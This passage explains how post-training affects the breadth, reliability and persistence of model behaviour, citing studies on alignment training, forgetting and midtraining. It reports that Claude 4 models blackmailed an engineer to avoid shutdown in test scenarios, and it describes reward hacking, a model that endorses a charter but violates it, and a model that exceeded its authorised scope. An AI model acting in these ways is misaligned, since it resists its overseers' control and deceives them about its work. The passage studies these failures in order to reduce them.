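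More data helps with some of these requirements but not all. It can make failures rarer, and varied data can help good behaviour carry over to new situations. The kind of data and the order of training seem to matter more than the amount for whether that behaviour lasts. Too much training of one kind can also make a model worse.

### Breadth

A single request often involves several behaviours. Suppose a model has to follow 20 rules about format, honesty, privacy and so on, and follows each one 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it follows all 20 only 82% of the time.

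Good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the training data was chat conversations, which had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat, but in the tests the models acted through software tools.

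Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests, using only transcripts in which the model avoided the unethical option. They then trained it on responses that also explained the values behind the choice. Finally, they used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions in three tests |
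|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Tripling the test-like data cut the failure rate from 3% to 1%, but the advice conversations achieved the same with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated assessment, although the conversations looked much less like the tests. Response quality was critical. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to match Anthropic's constitution, a document describing Claude's intended values and character, the failure rate was 19%.

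Training directly on the tested situation can hide a wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

Developers can sometimes add variety with little effort. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to existing chat exercises and varied the instructions, but left the users' requests unchanged. Reinforcement learning on the modified exercises substantially reduced misaligned behaviour, even though the tools were of no use for those requests.

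Some evidence also suggests that a developer doesn't have to cover every subject separately. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including some in domains outside the training data, and say the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Changing a model's behavior broadly therefore requires data varied enough to teach a general pattern, which may take far fewer examples than covering each situation.

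### Reliability

Rare situations are a strong reason to use many prompts and episodes. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of appearing in a set of 1,000 examples. It appears about 2.5 times on average in a reinforcement learning step of 25,088 episodes, the size Xiaomi used.

Those appearances may be spread unevenly across steps. If the situation depends on the prompt, all 16 attempts at that prompt will share it. Xiaomi used 1,568 prompts per step, so a prompt that comes up once in 10,000 would appear in only about one step in six. The table assumes a run of 30 steps with a new, randomly chosen prompt each time.

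| How often the situation occurs | Expected prompts in the run | Chance that it never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47 | almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.7 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.47 | 62% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05 | 95% |

A developer can include rare situations more often than they occur naturally, but only if it knows about them.

Showing that a model is reliable also takes a lot of testing. By the same 3/n rule as for problems a model never solves, a model that passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure probably has a true failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A service that handled a million requests a day could still have up to 1,000 failures daily. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, the model would have to pass about three million tests without a failure, and those tests would have to resemble real use.

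Small failure rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent makes a serious mistake on one action in 1,000, it has an 82% chance of completing 200 actions without one, and a 37% chance of completing 1,000. A user who sees one good answer learns almost nothing about failures this rare.

Kutasov and colleagues show that training can greatly reduce failures, but a 1% failure rate is still high for an action as serious as blackmail. The tests were designed to tempt the model, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. Reinforcement learning becomes inefficient at reducing the rate further, because each episode gives little reward signal when the model nearly always succeeds.

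### Persistence

Later training can weaken behaviour learned in an earlier stage. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They tested this in two ways on small models of the time.

The first experiment used a fine-tuning set divided into three equal parts, with the model saved after training on each part. Later versions were then trained on the responses of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the responses of later ones. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the last version was trained on the first version's responses, and 0.235 when the first was trained on the last version's responses.

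This is only indirect evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because the earlier versions' responses may have been easier to predict. Some of the differences were also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then reversed the training with 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first. But their text became less positive faster after a small number of negative reviews, then declined more slowly, and ended up less positive than the other models' text. The pattern was the same for safe conversation, and earlier research had also found that small fine-tuning sets can weaken safety training.

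Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the early decline was faster in the larger ones. It was also faster in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining, across a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

Ji and colleagues explain these results by comparing datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. In their formula, a disturbance from new training data affects each earlier dataset D so that

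size of D × change in KL divergence from D ≈ the same value for every dataset

If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the post-training set, the new data would move the model away from the post-training data about 1,000 times as far as from the pretraining data. But the derivation assumes the model learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence. The experiments support the direction of the effect but not this exact ratio.

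The models trained on more positive reviews declined faster, although the formula implies that a larger post-training set should hold up better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that more post-training makes behaviour last, but it went up to only 10,000 examples, and the result might differ with millions. Keeping examples of the desired behaviour in later stages would be safer.

Later training doesn't always work against earlier behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that their alignment improvements persisted through reinforcement learning, and that alignment kept improving during it. It is less clear whether such gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. Anthropic said it had not tested this in an August 2026 post on using automated researchers to fix alignment failures.

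### Interference

Training can damage unrelated abilities even when nothing in the data contradicts them. For example, Olmo 3's factual recall fell during reinforcement learning, and its chat score lost all its gains from DPO.

The damage depends on how far training moves the model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, with different settings, on each of three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained some by SFT and others by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks.

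SFT improved the new task at the expense of the old abilities, most severely in mathematics. Reinforcement learning reached similar scores on the new task with almost no loss. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was

average over new-task prompts of KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where π₀ is the model before training and π the model after it. A developer can measure this without testing any of the old abilities. A simple curve based on it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

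Shenfeld and colleagues studied the cause in a much smaller network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit. Suppose the network is shown an even digit and initially gives 50% probability to "4", 30% to "8" and 20% to odd labels. It could remove the odd labels and keep the even ones in proportion, with "4" at 62.5% and "8" at 37.5%, or it could put everything on "8". Both solutions are always correct, but the second moves the network much further. The KL divergence averaged over the new model's answers, as in the RLHF penalty, is 0.22 for the first and 1.20 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues instead average over the original model's answers, which makes the divergence infinite for both solutions because each removes labels that the original network sometimes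 gave. If both solutions left the same tiny probability on every label they would otherwise remove, this version would also be larger for the second.

Reinforcement learning tends towards the nearer solution because it reinforces answers the model already gives. SFT moves the model towards the answers in its examples, which may be far from the model's own. In the small network, the KL measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting of the clothing. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose SFT labels that minimised the divergence, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends more on the answers in the training data than on whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning.

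On this account, a small SFT set with unfamiliar answers could do more damage than many reinforcement learning episodes. But the language-model experiments used one small model and one new task at a time. A long reinforcement learning run on many tasks could still move a model far from where it started.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after training, on about 100 kinds of test question. It counts forgetting question by question because averages can hide it. Suppose a model scores 800 out of 1,000 both before and after training, but 100 answers that were right are now wrong and 100 that were wrong are now right. Its average is the same, although it has lost correct answers to 10% of the questions in the test.

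Some of those losses will be lucky guesses that the model failed to repeat. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues subtract the losses expected from guessing:

forgetting = share that went from right to wrong − (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a is the share of correct answers. With four options, the correction in the example is 1.3 points, which leaves 8.7% forgotten.

Forgetting after instruction tuning was low to moderate overall (moderate means 10% to 20%), but higher on questions about culture and factual knowledge. Training base models to reason caused similar forgetting and larger gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot less. The models from *s1* and *LIMO*, which were trained on only about a thousand reasoning examples each, forgot very little but also improved little outside mathematics, so small sets can preserve old abilities without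 adding broad new ones.

Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, Harmon and colleagues didn't find a clear difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. They compared released models, which vary in data, size and amount of training, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues used the same prompts for both methods. Harmon and colleagues' figures are a better guide to what happens in practice, and the controlled experiment is better evidence about the cause. Some of the measured forgetting may be reversible, since a model can keep a fact but stop giving it in response to a particular prompt.

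### The case against simply adding more

Extensive post-training doesn't guarantee a reliable model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October 2026 public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Astra almost certainly had a great deal of post-training, since it belongs to OpenAI's leading series. The case shows that a developer with very large resources can still fail to get dependable behaviour, though it doesn't show whether the training was too little, poorly chosen or itself part of the cause.

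More reinforcement learning can make a model worse if the rewards are faulty. Extra episodes can then encourage reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the intended work. This is similar to overoptimisation against a reward model, but it can also happen with a checking program. Xiaomi searched its tasks for such exploits and kept the confirmed rate below 2%, but even that could amount to about 500 episodes per step.

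The damage can spread beyond the faulty task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable rewards, and the models that learned to reward hack also showed strong emergent misalignment. More training on the same tasks is unlikely to fix this, because those tasks reward the behaviour that causes it.

Heavy training on narrow data can also cause forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found consistently high forgetting and few wider gains in OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained on large amounts of programming data. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mix, generally forgot less and gained more. Part of the programming models' loss came from not following instructions. When a multiple-choice question had numbers as options, they gave the number instead of the letter the prompt asked for.

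Extensive post-training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. As the pass@k experiments showed, long training on a small problem set can raise the success rate on the first attempt while reducing the range of problems the model solves in many attempts. A model that always tries the same approach also gives later reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to reinforce.

Mixing the stages may reduce both forgetting and loss of variety. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 124-million-parameter model on reasoning puzzles. One went through pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning in sequence. The other received mid-training data late in pretraining and throughout reinforcement learning. The mixed version reached higher pass@1 and pass@16 with the same total compute, and other experiments in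 the study showed that mixing can preserve broader abilities.

Both versions used an RL method that gives more weight to successes on hard problems. Each correct answer gets the weight

1 / (share of attempts at the problem that are correct)

and wrong answers get zero. With 16 attempts, one correct answer gets a weight of 16, while eight correct answers get 2 each, so the two problems have equal total weight. Under the simplest rule, in which all correct answers count the same, the easier problem would get eight times as much. This weighting should help to preserve variety, but it can't explain the advantage of mixing, because the sequential version used it too. The model was tiny and the puzzles artificial, so a large assistant might benefit less.

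### Moving behavioural data earlier

If models fall back on what they learn in pretraining, developers could try to change that. Before or during mid-training, several groups have trained models on articles, stories and other documents about how an AI should behave. This would ideally give post-training a better starting point and reduce how much of it is needed.

The main experiments come from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026), work by Kutasov and colleagues, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026).

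| Study | Model | Behavioural documents | What survived later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million added late | a large gain after SFT and DPO; no RL test |
| OpenAI | similar to o4-mini | 340 million tokens | a small gain on multiple-choice questions after RL, none on agent tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude models | 14 million tokens of stories in one test, more in others | gains persisted through RL |
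| Baines and colleagues (RL test) | 26 billion parameters | 190 million tokens | little of the effect after RL without written reasoning |

Tice and colleagues trained a model with about 1% of its training tokens coming from added documents in which an AI considers a harmful action and chooses a better one. They then asked the model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of invented scenarios. Adding the documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on scenarios like those in the documents, and from 40% to 6% on a separate set that no document had been written for.

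The difference remained after SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 comparisons. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last billion tokens of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, and used about a tenth as many documents. Adding the documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

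This comparison is somewhat unfair to post-training, because the safety examples used in training mainly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, not the deception and power-seeking in the test. Choosing one of two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task.

OpenAI trained a stronger model on some of the same documents, then applied SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. It left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. In chat tests, models trained on documents about good AI behaviour usually did about as well as those trained on documents about bad AI behaviour, and both usually did at least as well as a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that simply making the subject of alignment more prominent may have helped. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the average differences were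 not significant.

Kutasov and colleagues had better results with documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement over OpenAI's results may be partly because the documents described the intended character in more detail than OpenAI's fictional scenarios did. Anthropic also combines the documents and stories with carefully written demonstrations and varied reinforcement learning tasks, and reports that all three kinds of training help.

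Training a model on documents that explain its intended behaviour and the reasons for it can make later fine-tuning more efficient. In experiments on this method, called Model Spec midtraining, Anthropic used 41 million tokens of documents and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding the documents gave better results than fine-tuning alone at every size. This is good evidence that some fine-tuning data makes up for what the model didn't learn earlier, although the 41 million tokens are also additional training.

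Baines and colleagues tested how firmly such documents fix a motive. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

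Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still answered correctly about the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so the change would not have shown up in a chat test. A small error in post-training data can therefore outweigh a very large number of earlier documents.

The documents also worked poorly for rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. They raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The benefit was smaller when the documents described those rules without showing an AI applying them. In a second setting, an invented programming language, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell during fine-tuning.

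Baines and colleagues then replaced SFT with reinforcement learning in a 26-billion-parameter model. The documents had increased charter-following by 34 points after SFT, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. These experiments used invented worlds and mostly one run per setting, and the researchers expect that leading developers have better methods.

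Jose and Stastny found a similar gap between a model's statements and how it responds to training. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that a model that later learned to hack would not become misaligned more broadly. The models described reward hacking favourably, but reinforcement learning on the exploitable tasks still made them broadly misaligned. In the same setting, presenting the hacking as acceptable during reinforcement learning prevented the broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can predictably add new associations but do not easily override ones the model already has.
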